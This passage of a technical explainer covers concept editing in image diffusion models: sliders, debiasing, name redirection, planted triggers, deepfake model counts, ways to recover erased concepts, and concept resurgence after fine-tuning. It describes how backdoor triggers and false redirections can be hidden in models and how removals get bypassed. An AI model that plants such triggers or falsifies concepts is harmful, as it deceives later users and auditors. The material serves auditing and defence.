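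In a real cross-attention layer, doubling the output for a word can more than double its effect, because UCE edits both keys and values. Suppose that at one patch of the picture, "lighthouse" has a score of 1 and the only other token has a score of 0. The softmax gives "lighthouse" a weight of 0.73. Doubling its key raises the score to 2 and the weight to 0.88. Because the value is doubled too, the word contributes about 2.4 times as much as before. If the score is negative, doubling the key lowers the weight instead. For a moderate increase, a factor far below two is a better starting point.

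Task vectors are even easier to reverse, because the editor can add the recorded weight change to strengthen the concept instead of subtracting it to weaken it. To reverse gradient ascent, the editor trains the model in the ordinary way on pictures of the concept. MACE has no equally simple reverse, because the editor would have to decide how much attention to the target word is enough.

### Concept Sliders

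The best-known constructive use combines both signs in one edit. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, train a LoRA that strengthens one attribute and weakens its opposite. For an age slider, the target concept $c_t$ might be "person", the attribute to raise $c_+$ "old person", and the attribute to lower $c_-$ "young person". The training target is

$$\Phi_{\theta^*}(z_t,c_t) + \eta\left[\Phi_{\theta^*}(z_t,c_+) - \Phi_{\theta^*}(z_t,c_-)\right]$$

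If the three predictions for some number are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, the target with $\eta = 1$ is 0.8.

The LoRA stores its weight change as a product of two narrow matrices, $\Delta W = BA$, which is added to the original weights when the model runs, giving $W = W_0 + \alpha\,\Delta W$. For a layer with 768 inputs and 320 outputs, a LoRA of rank 4 holds 4,352 numbers, compared with 245,760 for a full weight change. The user picks $\alpha$ for each picture. Zero gives the original model, larger values make people look older, and negative values make them look younger. A slider needs only one training run to cover all strengths, while ESD needs a new run for each. Changing the sign of $\alpha$ exactly reverses the weight change but only roughly reverses the change in the picture, because the network isn't linear.

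A single pair of prompts often changes other attributes along with the intended one. For example, old people in the training pictures may differ from young people in more than age. Gandikota and colleagues therefore repeat the comparison with different values of the attributes that should stay fixed, such as race, and add up the differences. Both prompts in each pair name the same race, so race largely cancels out and age remains.

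The main tests of the slider method used Stable Diffusion XL and compared it with Prompt-to-Prompt, which edits a picture by manipulating its attention maps. One score measured how much closer the picture came to the description of the edit, and another, LPIPS, measured how different it looked from the original. For age, the slider moved the first score by 3.93 and Prompt-to-Prompt moved it by 1.10, while LPIPS was 0.06 for the slider and 0.15 for Prompt-to-Prompt. For making objects rusty, the two methods had nearly the same effect, but the slider changed the rest of the picture much less. This is partly because the slider switches on only after the first denoising steps, when the original model has already fixed the layout. But another method in the comparison also started late, and its LPIPS for age was 0.13, so timing can't explain the whole difference.

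These scores cover a single positive setting. The evidence for the negative direction consists mostly of example pictures, which do show the opposite effect.

Sliders can also learn from pairs of pictures when words are too imprecise. Training applies the LoRA with a positive weight to one picture in each pair and a negative weight to the other. Gandikota and colleagues used pairs with small and large eyes to train a slider that enlarged the average eye area 2.75 times. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) uses positive and negative passes in a similar way on a flow-matching model. The sign of the adapter's weight switches the lights in a scene on or off, so the symmetry isn't limited to the older U-Net models. *FreeSliders* (2025) needs no training and extends the idea to audio and video.

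### Balancing the pictures of a profession

Stable Diffusion 1.4 showed women in only 6 percent of its pictures for "CEO". Correcting such a default means strengthening one attribute of a concept and weakening another until they appear in the desired proportions. For UCE, Gandikota and colleagues do this by choosing the target output

$$v_i^* = W^{\text{old}}\left(c_i + \alpha_1a_1 + \dots + \alpha_pa_p\right)$$

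where $c_i$ is the embedding of the profession, each $a$ is the embedding of an attribute such as "female" or "male", and each $\alpha$ sets how much of it to add or take away.

The program finds the right amounts by trial because nobody can calculate them in advance. It generates test pictures for each profession, classifies them with CLIP, and compares the proportions with the desired ones. It then adjusts each $\alpha$ according to the gap, solves the UCE equation, and repeats the process. For "CEO", the gap for women is 0.44, so a step size of 0.5 (an invented value) would add 0.22 of "female" and subtract 0.22 of "male". Once a profession comes within five percentage points of its goal, the program moves it to the preserve set, because later edits could otherwise change its proportions.

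The published pseudocode subtracts the desired proportion from the current one. With a positive step size, this would add more of whichever gender already dominates and make the bias worse. This is presumably a mistake in the write-up, since the measured results show the bias decreasing, but the sign is worth checking here too before implementing the procedure from the paper.

Gandikota and colleagues generated 250 pictures per profession and reported how far the proportions were from equal. Converted into the share of the more common gender, where 50 percent is perfect balance, some of their results are:

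| Profession | Original model | After UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 100% | 53% |
| Cook | 91% | 52% |
| CEO | 94% | 64% |
| Developer | 95% | 76% |
| Writer | 58% | 66% |
| Counsellor | 53% | 70% |
| Average over the full list of professions | 84% | 61% |

The average is a clear improvement. TIME, an earlier closed-form method that limits weight changes only in general and has no preserve set, left the more common gender at 72 percent. But writers and counsellors started fairly balanced and became less so. Counsellors started within the five-point margin, so the program should have protected them from the first round. Apparently the preserve set did not keep them balanced, which is possible because UCE only minimises the total error. An auditor should therefore check each profession separately.

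Gandikota and colleagues also used CLIP to assess gender both during the adjustment and in the final measurement, so any systematic mistakes it makes would affect both. For race, they considered automatic classification too unreliable and showed only example pictures.

Balancing one attribute can disturb another. In tests of the original model, "a black person" produced men in 48 percent of pictures and "a native american person" in 96 percent, so an edit that added more Native American people to a profession could also add more men. Adding a single word to a prompt can also change the gender balance. "Person" gave an even split of men and women, while "successful person" gave 88 percent men, and an edit to "doctor" does not necessarily carry over to "successful doctor".

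### Updating a name, or falsifying it

Redirection can also correct what a model draws for a less common name. Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws the wrong thing for "snowbird" but can draw the same bird under its more common name, "junco". *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces EMCID, a method for making many such corrections at once. For each phrase, EMCID searches for a small change inside the text encoder that makes both the embedding and the predicted noise resemble those for the better-known name. It then writes all the changes into the encoder with a closed-form calculation much like UCE's. The search takes about a minute and a half per concept on a gaming graphics card, and the final calculation takes under ten seconds for 300 concepts.

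For 140 names the model had misunderstood, EMCID raised an image classifier's average confidence in the right answer by 0.57 with simple prompts and 0.35 with more varied ones. The classifier's confidence on concepts outside the list fell noticeably, by 0.14. UCE didn't improve results for these names and ruined the model's general ability to follow prompts. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to UCE working only on the text side, without checking how the result affects the denoiser.

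Another of their examples updates "the US president" to Joe Biden. That edit was correct in 2024 but has been wrong since January 2025, and copies downloaded before then would still contain it. The equation has no term for whether the destination is true, so an editor could redirect the phrase to anyone, or make the name of one town produce pictures of another. Xiong and colleagues warn that somebody could use EMCID to inject disinformation into a model, and urge people who distribute edited models to disclose exactly which concepts they changed. This is good advice, but people who edit models to deceive are much less likely to follow it than honest editors.

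*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that adversaries might reverse its erasure method so that a model turns pictures of clothed people into explicit ones. *CE-SDWV* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) raises the same possibility for its own method, which adjusts the text embedding each time the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. It also warns that erasure could suppress legitimate art, and that the choice of concepts could disadvantage particular groups.

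All three papers warn about what could happen, but none describes an observed case. The two on explicit content come from overlapping teams with the same lead researcher, so they shouldn't count as independent assessments. The sign symmetry makes the warnings technically plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone has found this approach worth using.

### Planted triggers

Somebody will probably notice a redirection, because it affects everyone who uses the redirected phrase. A planted trigger, or backdoor, is harder to find. It ties a hidden behaviour to a particular word or phrase, and the model behaves normally without it. For example, a tampered model could draw lighthouses correctly but produce a teapot whenever the prompt also contains "marmalade". Tests of general image quality would come out normal, and an auditor who didn't know the word would have little reason to try it.

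Researchers have planted triggers by tampering with training data, the text encoder, and the small files people use to personalise a model. *REDEditing* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows that closed-form edits can also plant them.

The same mechanism can also restrict how a concept is used. *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes this for textual inversion, a technique that learns a new word from a few pictures. Training changes only the new word's embedding, not the model's weights, and produces a tiny file that others can add to their own copy of the model. Suppose somebody wants to share such a file for the Eiffel Tower without helping anyone make fake news pictures of the tower burning. They train the new word on ordinary prompts paired with pictures of the tower, and on prompts containing "on fire" paired with pictures of a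 red teapot. A user who later asks for the tower on fire gets the teapot.

In four test cases with one forbidden word or phrase each, human inspectors judged that 99 to 100 percent of the pictures didn't show the forbidden combination, compared with 2 to 23 percent for ordinary files. The word "fire" alone also triggered the block in 99.5 percent of cases. Permitted prompts gave pictures slightly less faithful to the subject. With a list of three forbidden terms, the success rate was still 99 percent, but features of the substitute pictures began to mix, and an alarm clock came out shaped like a teapot. A single embedding has room for only a short list, so synonyms are likely to be a problem.

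The protection covers only the file. Wu and colleagues assume that users can't make their own file, which is a strong assumption for anyone who has a few photographs of the subject. If the subject is as famous as the Eiffel Tower, a user can type its real name instead of using the file. The proposal makes most sense for a subject that the base model doesn't know and that appears in few pictures, such as an artist's unpublished character. Whether it counts as a safeguard or as tampering depends largely on whether the owner tells users which words are blocked.

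### What people have made

The best evidence of amplification in practice comes from a count of models made to depict real people. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched Civitai, a site where people share image models, for variants that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, which were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released the first FLUX models. More than 2,800 people uploaded these variants, and one of them uploaded 975.

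The researchers then examined popular Stable Diffusion and FLUX variants on Civitai and Hugging Face, another model-sharing site, and identified 2,083 that targeted a real person. Of these, 96 percent depicted women. Nothing in the model descriptions indicated that any of the people had consented. Some were hardly public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

These figures are better evidence of how available the tools are than of how people used them. Hawkins and colleagues didn't generate any pictures, for ethical reasons, and judged each model's purpose by its name, tags and description. About 15 percent of the "Celebrity" variants had the tag "sexy", while far fewer had openly explicit tags. The tags probably understate sexual use, because Civitai prohibited sexualised depictions of real people and uploaders therefore had reason to be discreet. The count also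 leaves out everything people share privately.

According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would remove all models depicting identifiable people, including those in the study. It cannot remove copies that people had already downloaded.

Most of the "Celebrity" variants were made by fine-tuning. Four-fifths were tagged "LoRA", and the study doesn't identify any as closed-form edits. Fine-tuning suits this purpose better than UCE, which works from text embeddings and can only rearrange what the model has already learned, so it can't teach the model a private person's face. EMCID can work from reference pictures, which Xiong and colleagues say earlier closed-form methods couldn't do. Fine-tuning has always worked from pictures. Hawkins and colleagues found that it needs only a small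 set of them and a consumer-grade computer, and that sites and tutorials have made it accessible to people with little expertise.

The editing methods therefore seem to add little for someone who has an open-weights model and wants pictures of a particular kind. They are faster, but fine-tuning a LoRA is already quick, and saving a minute is unlikely to change what anyone decides to do. Restricting research on closed-form edits to prevent misuse would probably have little effect on the supply of deepfake models.

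The case is different for someone who wants to deceive the model's later users, because a closed-form edit needs no pictures, can change many concepts at once, and leaves most other output nearly the same. These qualities make it attractive for honest erasure, but they would also make a false redirection or a planted trigger harder to notice. How often this happens is unknown. The Oxford count relied on uploaders' descriptions of their own models, which would not mention a change the uploader wanted to hide.

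## Testing whether a removed concept is gone

The usual way to test an edit is to prompt the model with the concept's name and count how often a classifier finds the concept in the images. An edit has to pass this test, but passing is weak evidence that the concept is gone, because the edit targeted that name. If no churches appear for "a picture of a church", that mainly confirms that the edit did what it was built to do. It gives hardly any information about whether the model will still draw a church for "a stone building with a steeple and a graveyard".

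Longer lists of prompts help only to a limited extent. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) cites evidence that fixed lists can make an edit look more robust than it is, because edited models still produce the concept in response to indirect hints or unusual combinations. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) object more broadly that a model may still contain a concept that never appears in its test pictures.

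If an edited model draws a meadow for "church", it may have lost the ability to draw churches, or the word may no longer lead to them. In the second case the model has residual knowledge, meaning it can still produce the concept, but not from ordinary prompts. The meadow doesn't show which has happened, because a text-to-image model draws something coherent even when given a meaningless string of letters.

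### Avoidance and destruction

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) bases its theory of erasure on these two possibilities, which it calls avoidance and destruction. (Kevin Lu, the lead author, is not the Lu of the MACE paper.) Under avoidance, the edit changes where a prompt leads but leaves the model able to draw the concept, much as deleting an entry from a book's index leaves the page in place. Under destruction, the edit makes the model unlikely to produce the concept, whatever the input. The prompt still steers the model toward the concept, so the model produces something similar that it can still draw.

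The two mechanisms should produce different test results. If the model only avoids a concept, the concept should return when someone tries to produce it another way, and prompts for it should give varied, fairly arbitrary pictures. If the concept has been destroyed, it should stay away in every test and prompts for it should give much the same replacement each time, but similar concepts should be damaged more. UCE looks like an obvious case of avoidance because it only redirects prompts, while gradient ascent looks like destruction because it makes the model worse at drawing the concept.

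### Seven edits under four kinds of test

Lu and colleagues used seven methods to erase concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The concepts were ten objects, including churches, parachutes and tench (a freshwater fish), and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. Several of the researchers had helped invent ESD, UCE or the task-vector method, so they were partly testing their own work.

The table shows how often an image classifier recognised the erased object. The percentages exclude the three styles, which the researchers scored by CLIP similarity. The classifier recognised these objects in only about 78 percent of the unedited model's pictures, so 78 percent is the practical maximum. In the last column, higher numbers are better.

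| Method | By name | Learned word | Adversarial prompt | Finishing a picture after 5 steps | Finishing a picture after 10 steps | Added noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
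| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

The learned word and the adversarial prompt are both optimised inputs, which a program with full access to the model finds by searching for something that brings the concept back. The search for a learned word uses textual inversion. When the prompt named the erased object, it appeared in 4.4 percent of UCE's pictures and 0.0 percent of STEREO's. With a learned word, it appeared in 71.2 percent of UCE's pictures, almost as often as in the unedited model's, but in only 6.3 percent of STEREO's. Gradient ascent stayed at 0.6 percent.

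The results for RECE, which is meant to remove leftover embeddings, are a good reason to run more than one search. The adversarial prompts recovered the object in only 7.2 percent of cases, but the learned words recovered it in 58.2 percent. Judged by the adversarial prompts alone, RECE would have seemed close to STEREO.

The learned-word figures are uncertain evidence that a model has kept a removed concept. People also use textual inversion to teach a model subjects that weren't in its training data, so some of the successes may be new learning rather than recall. The low figures for gradient ascent and task vectors show that the technique doesn't work on every model, but those edits also did more general damage, which could make any word harder to learn. The distinction matters less for auditing than for theory, because somebody with the model files and some pictures can get the object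 back either way.

The edits that best kept the erased concept from coming back also did the most damage to other concepts. For each erased concept, the researchers generated pictures of the other twelve, and the classifier recognised 75.0 percent after UCE, 52.8 percent after STEREO and 52.2 percent after gradient ascent. The pattern held across all seven methods, with minor exceptions. But they tested each method at only one setting. ESD, for instance, trained for 200 steps, while the original paper used 1,000. A stronger ESD or a gentler gradient ascent might strike a different balance, and seven methods are too few to show that every method faces this trade-off.

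The classifier can also make an edit look better than it is. Gradient ascent has one of the lowest recognition rates by name but the highest CLIP similarity to the erased concept, 24.3 compared with 19.6 for STEREO. Its pictures may still resemble the concept even when the classifier doesn't recognize it. The scores vary by about three points, so this is only weak evidence, but it is a good reason to look at the pictures.

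#### Giving the model part of the picture

In the tests with partly finished images, the unedited model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest. With 10 steps from the unedited model, UCE completed a recognisable object in 62.1 percent of cases. STEREO, which had resisted both searches, did so in 3.2 percent of cases with 5 steps and 21.2 percent with 10.

The unedited model supplies some of the concept here, because the early steps largely fix the layout. A network that had never learned about churches might also finish some of them from a rough outline. But the model edited with gradient ascent completed only 3.2 percent after 10 steps, so an outline isn't always enough. The test also resembles ordinary use, since many image tools let people start from an existing picture.

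Inpainting results need more cautious interpretation. Lu and colleagues covered a square in the middle of a picture and had each edited model fill it in. The classifier then recognised the object in 62 to 69 percent of pictures, depending on the editing method, compared with 78 percent for the unedited model. But the square covered only 19 percent of the picture, and the classifier also saw the untouched surroundings, so it could have recognised a church, for example, from those alone.

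The CLIP scores are more informative, because the researchers calculated them for the filled square alone. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9 and STEREO 22.7. The model edited with task vectors had resisted the learned words, but it scored 25.9, close to UCE, and filled in a recognisable piece of *The Starry Night*. It may have done this partly by continuing the visible brushwork.

#### Adding noise, and watching the replacement

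A third kind of test needs no search for an input. It adds extra random noise during generation, which can move the process further from its usual path. In some cases this brought back a church when both kinds of optimised input had failed. The averages are harder to interpret, because the researchers made 24 versions for each prompt and kept the one with the highest CLIP score. If every ordinary picture from ESD-x had an independent 3.6 percent chance of showing the object, 59 percent of batches of 24 would include at least one picture of it. So the number of tries may explain part of the increase.

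One comparison varied the sampler, the program that carries out the denoising steps. With the default sampler, which adds no randomness during denoising, the erased concepts appeared close to 0 percent of the time. With a standard sampler that adds randomness, they appeared in 13 percent of pictures for ESD-u, 17 percent for UCE and 20 percent for ESD-x. The result of a test by name can therefore depend on a setting that many users change for other reasons.

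Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that added noise gives the concept a probability above zero. They assume that traces of the concept remain, so the proof can't be evidence of those traces.

Finally, the researchers gradually increased the strength of each edit and watched what replaced the concept. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to settle on one consistent alternative, while the two ESD variants gave more varied pictures, as the theory predicts. The researchers acknowledge that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent alternative too. An editor who picks a specific anchor is deliberately choosing a consistent alternative, so this test is of little use for an edit that redirects "church" to "barn".

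The theory fits UCE, ESD and gradient ascent fairly well. STEREO and task vectors look destructive in some tests and less so in others, so an auditor can't safely predict the result of one test from another.

### Rebuilding a given picture

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) took a picture of an erased concept, along with its caption, and worked backwards through the edited model to find starting noise, or a seed, from which the same model generates the picture again. This procedure, called inversion, doesn't look for a new prompt. They tested nine erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with up to six concepts each: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench.

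Their reasoning is that a model without the concept shouldn't have a seed that is both likely and able to produce a good picture of it. They measure the quality of the picture by its peak signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

Here MSE is the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt pictures, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They count 25 decibels or more as high quality, which means a typical pixel error of about 6 percent of the full range or less.

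For the seed $z$, they calculate how improbable it would be as a draw of pure random noise:

$$-\log p(z) = \frac{k}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i^2$$

where $k$ is 16,384, the number of values in a seed. They do this for a set $E$ of pictures showing the erased concept and a reference set $R$ of everyday photographs without it. Then they compare both sets of scores with those of real random noise, $\mathcal{N}$:

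$$d = \frac{\text{EMD}(E,\mathcal{N})}{\text{EMD}(R,\mathcal{N})}$$

The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how far one distribution has to shift to match another. A value near 1 means the seeds for the erased concept are about as ordinary as those for other photographs. Effective erasure should give a high value.

None of the methods did. For churches, the edited models rebuilt the pictures at 28.7 to 28.8 decibels, a classifier found a church in 96 percent of them, and the relative distance $d$ ranged from 1.78 to 2.17. The unedited model scored 28.7 decibels, 96 percent and 2.06. In a further experiment, Rusanovsky and colleagues found at least ten clearly different seeds for each picture tested, and they conclude from this that it may be impossible to erase a concept completely.

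These near-identical scores could mean that the edits removed nothing, or that the test gives the same result whatever the model retains. The tench scores suggest a weakness in the measure. Most edited models scored about 0.5 for tench, and the paper treats values below 1 as a sign that a model still retains the concept. But the unedited model also scored 0.52, so the low value probably comes from the fish pictures rather than from any edit.

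#### Could the model draw a new one?

A seed contains exactly as many numbers as the compressed picture that the model turns it into, so it can carry a complete description of that picture. The network may only have to decode it. A program that contained no learned information and returned its input unchanged would also rebuild every picture perfectly.

Two experiments show that this happens in practice. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran inversion on an untrained network with random weights, and the network closely reproduced portraits of Taylor Swift. *A Sampling-Based Domain Generalization Study with Diffusion Generative Models* (2023) reports that a model trained only on dog faces could accurately rebuild pictures of churches and people. A model's ability to rebuild a picture therefore doesn't show that it could generate the same subject on its own.

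The likelihood score was meant to exclude such cases, but it depends only on the overall size of the numbers in the seed, not their arrangement. *There and Back Again* (2024) found that the numbers in seeds recovered by standard inversion are much more correlated than those in real noise. Rusanovsky and colleagues used a refined method, so the correlation may be weaker in their experiments. They also note that an all-zero seed has the best possible likelihood but produces a poor picture, which is why they use relative scores.

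One result does support their test. When they cut up a church picture, shuffled the pieces and inverted the shuffled picture, the quality of the reconstruction dropped to 15 decibels, a typical error of 18 percent, so the procedure doesn't rebuild everything equally well. But a shuffled picture is unlike any natural photograph, and the dog-face model accurately rebuilt natural photographs of things it wasn't trained on.

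Xiang and colleagues tried to fix the method by adding a penalty. With the random network, the values had shrunk on the way from picture to seed, when they should have grown towards the size of real noise. With the penalty, a face recognition program no longer identified the person in their three examples from the random network, but edited Stable Diffusion models still reproduced most of the erased objects. For example, a classifier recognised 78 percent of the churches rebuilt in models edited with STEREO, while the best text-based attack succeeded in 10 percent of cases.

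This is better evidence than before, but the control is too easy to beat. A random network can't draw anything, while an edited model can still draw walls, windows and sky in perspective. A fairer control would be a model trained on ordinary pictures with no churches in them. Without that comparison, rebuilding a given picture of a church doesn't show that the edited model could produce a new one. Rebuilding is also of limited use to anyone who wants the erased content, because they need to have the picture already.

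Learned words are more convincing because they lead to new pictures instead of copies. Shi and colleagues also test for new pictures, but by intervening inside the network. Using sparse autoencoders, they compare the original and edited models to find features that respond less strongly to the concept after the edit. They then feed fixed patterns from the original model into the edited one and check whether the concept returns in types of scene set aside for testing. Across six erasure methods and four kinds of content, they find that a model can pass the output test and still respond to these patterns. This suggests that the parts needed to draw the concept still work, though it doesn't prove that the edited model could find the patterns without the original.

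### When the test matches the edit

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, November 2026) provides a clear example of a test that an edit can't fail, although it studies image embeddings rather than image generators. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that programs such as CLIP use to represent pictures. He, Li and colleagues used an erasure method called LEACE to remove attributes of faces, such as blond hair, from the embeddings of CLIP and three other encoders.

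LEACE gives pictures with and without the attribute the same average embedding. This defeats any linear classifier, which only adds up weighted values. Suppose every picture without the attribute has the value 0, and those with it are split evenly between −1 and 1. Both groups average 0, so no linear score ranks one group above the other. But a classifier that can square the value separates them perfectly.

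The researchers scored classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen picture with the attribute ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. On the data used for the erasure, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5, as the mathematics guarantees. On new data it scored between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the encoder. A small neural network, which isn't restricted to linear scores, recovered the attribute with an AUROC of 0.863 to 0.903.

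Averages over a whole population can also hide traces of a removed concept. In a second experiment, He and colleagues erased signs of a chest tube from X-ray embeddings. The edited embeddings passed two common checks on the whole population, but a classifier that was also given the diagnosis could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with a score of 0.771.

Image generators need their own experiments, but an auditor can easily repeat the mistake of testing UCE only with the phrases on its erase list. That test checks whether the program solved its equation, not whether the model can still generate the concept.

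### A test protocol

Suppose the publisher claims to have removed the illustrator's style, and an auditor has the files of both the original and the edited model. A reasonable sequence is:

1. Before generating anything, write down what counts as her style, what kind of user the claim covers and what rate would be acceptable. It is tempting to decide afterwards that a borderline picture doesn't count.
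2. Switch off the filters and run every test on the original model as well. If a test can't find her style there, it can't clear the edited model. A model that never learned her style would be a valuable second comparison, if one exists.
3. Ask for the style by name, then with wording that the editor didn't use, including misspellings, her book titles and plain descriptions. Somebody who didn't make the edit should write these prompts. Use many seeds and all the samplers that users are likely to choose.
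4. If the model accepts pictures, test reference images, unfinished pictures and gaps to fill. Score only what the edited model has drawn.
5. Have a specialist search for optimised inputs in more than one way, and add a test inside the network. Publish the success rates but keep the inputs private.
6. Show the pictures to people who know her work, mixed with real examples and with pictures in other styles, without telling them which is which. Standard classifiers are unlikely to recognise a living illustrator.
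7. Report each test separately, along with the number of pictures, and give the worst result as much prominence as the average.

The auditor should also measure damage to similar styles and repeat the tests after harmless fine-tuning. If the model came from an unknown source, all these tests may still miss a trigger planted before the erasure. Braun, Grebe and colleagues found in *Erased but Not Forgotten* (2026) that such triggers can survive erasure by six different methods.

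If the style appears in none of $n$ independent pictures, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the 95 percent confidence level. So 300 clean pictures are consistent with a rate of 1 percent, and at that rate someone who generates several hundred could expect to see the style a few times. The judges will also miss some cases, and if they recognise her style in only 78 percent of the original model's imitations, the upper limit for 300 pictures rises to about 1.3 percent.

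If a model passes, the auditor can say that the tested version, with the tested prompts and settings, produced the style in less than a stated share of pictures, and that the listed searches recovered it at a stated rate. A publisher can act on this result, but it doesn't show that the model no longer contains the style or that a better search would fail to recover it.

Failures are usually easier to interpret. If an ordinary prompt repeatedly gives pictures that the judges attribute to her, the edit hasn't worked. If only an optimised input does, the edit may still be enough to stop casual users, but not determined people who have the files. Rebuilding a copy of one of her existing pictures doesn't by itself show that the edit failed.

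An auditor who has just API access can run only the prompting tests and, if the service accepts images, the image tests. The results describe the service on that day, not the model's weights.

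## Whether a removal survives further training

People usually fine-tune open-weights models, for example on a pet, a product range or a drawing style, mostly without any interest in what the publisher removed. This training can bring back an erased concept, which is called concept resurgence. Somebody can also restore the concept on purpose by training on pictures of it, but an accidental return is better evidence of what the edit left behind, because the new training images didn't include the concept. If a model can draw an erased film star after training on portraits of other people, its weights must still have held information about the star's face.

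### Harmless fine-tuning

*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD, UCE, MACE, SDD, EraseDiff, SalUn and SHS. SDD trains the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt, and EraseDiff sets up erasure as two nested optimisation problems. SalUn and SHS first pick out the weights that matter most for the concept and then train those.

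The researchers tested four erasure tasks: 100 celebrities, the film character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), and unsafe content such as violence and harassment. After each edit, they fine-tuned the model on harmless images from the same general area. For the celebrities, they used 25 pictures each of ten other famous people and trained for 1,000 steps, in most cases with a LoRA. The table shows how often a classifier found the erased content before and after this training.

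| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0% → 10% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 10% | 0.0% → 35.5% | No usable model |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0% → 37% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 0% → 13% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 0% → 10% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
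| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10% → 27% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

Further training on portraits of ten other people reversed nearly all of ESD's removal of the celebrities and about a third of MACE's, but hardly affected UCE's. In a smaller test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the score for the removed content rose from 29.1 to 92.9 percent with ESD and from 0.2 to 0.4 percent with UCE.

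The starting values matter as much as the changes. UCE also looks stable on unsafe content, because it removed little to begin with and further training had little to reverse. Its figure started at 65 percent, on prompts chosen because they usually produce inappropriate pictures. SalUn's 91.3 percent for objects also mostly reflects a failure to erase them in the first place. The Iron Man figures come from few pictures and have wide error margins, so only EraseDiff's rise is clear.

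Suriyakumar and colleagues then varied the amount of training for a MACE model with ten erased celebrities. More pictures and more steps both brought back more faces, but a small number of either was enough to have an effect. The recognition rate was 16 percent with 50 pictures and the full 1,000 steps, and 12 percent with 250 pictures and only 20 steps.

An erased object can also reappear when the prompt asks for something else. After MACE had erased cars and the model had gone through harmless fine-tuning, "a photo of an airplane" produced a car. This was rare. Across 2,000 prompts for other objects, the highest rate for any method was 0.8 percent, and UCE reached 0.4 percent in one of the two tests. An auditor who only asks for the erased objects by name would miss these cases.

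The harmless pictures here were portraits of celebrities, which closely resemble the erased portraits. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, report that an erased concept returns more strongly the more the new pictures resemble it. They also found resurgence after fine-tuning on pictures of Pokémon, which have little to do with the nudity that ESD had removed. The share of unsafe pictures rose from 3.9 to 20.0 percent when both the erasure and the fine-tuning used LoRAs, and from 9.2 to 13.6 percent when both changed the full model. It stayed about the same when a LoRA followed a full-model erasure.

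The same researchers saw something similar in FLUX.1, a flow-matching transformer. When prompted for an artist's signature, it produced one in 3 percent of images before fine-tuning on the Pokémon pictures and in 25 percent afterwards, although those pictures had no signatures. Black Forest Labs had not published what it did to align FLUX.1, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had suppressed signatures deliberately. The result still suggests that the newer architecture offers no protection by itself.

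The fine-tuning method also affects whether a removed concept returns. In *Erased but Recoverable*, the researchers erased guns from Stable Diffusion and then taught the model a particular dog from four photographs. After erasure with ESD, guns appeared in 2 percent of test pictures. After the further training, they appeared in 24 percent with DreamBooth, a method that ties a subject to a rare word, but in only 6 percent with a LoRA. A publisher who tries one kind of fine-tuning and sees nothing return therefore can't assume the removal will survive other kinds.

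### Why other pictures can undo an edit

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain resurgence with a model simple enough for proofs. A single matrix $W$ replaces the network and multiplies a noisy picture $x_t$ to predict the noise $n$ in it. Training lowers the squared error:

$$L_t(W) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert Wx_t - n\rVert^2\right], \qquad x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,n$$

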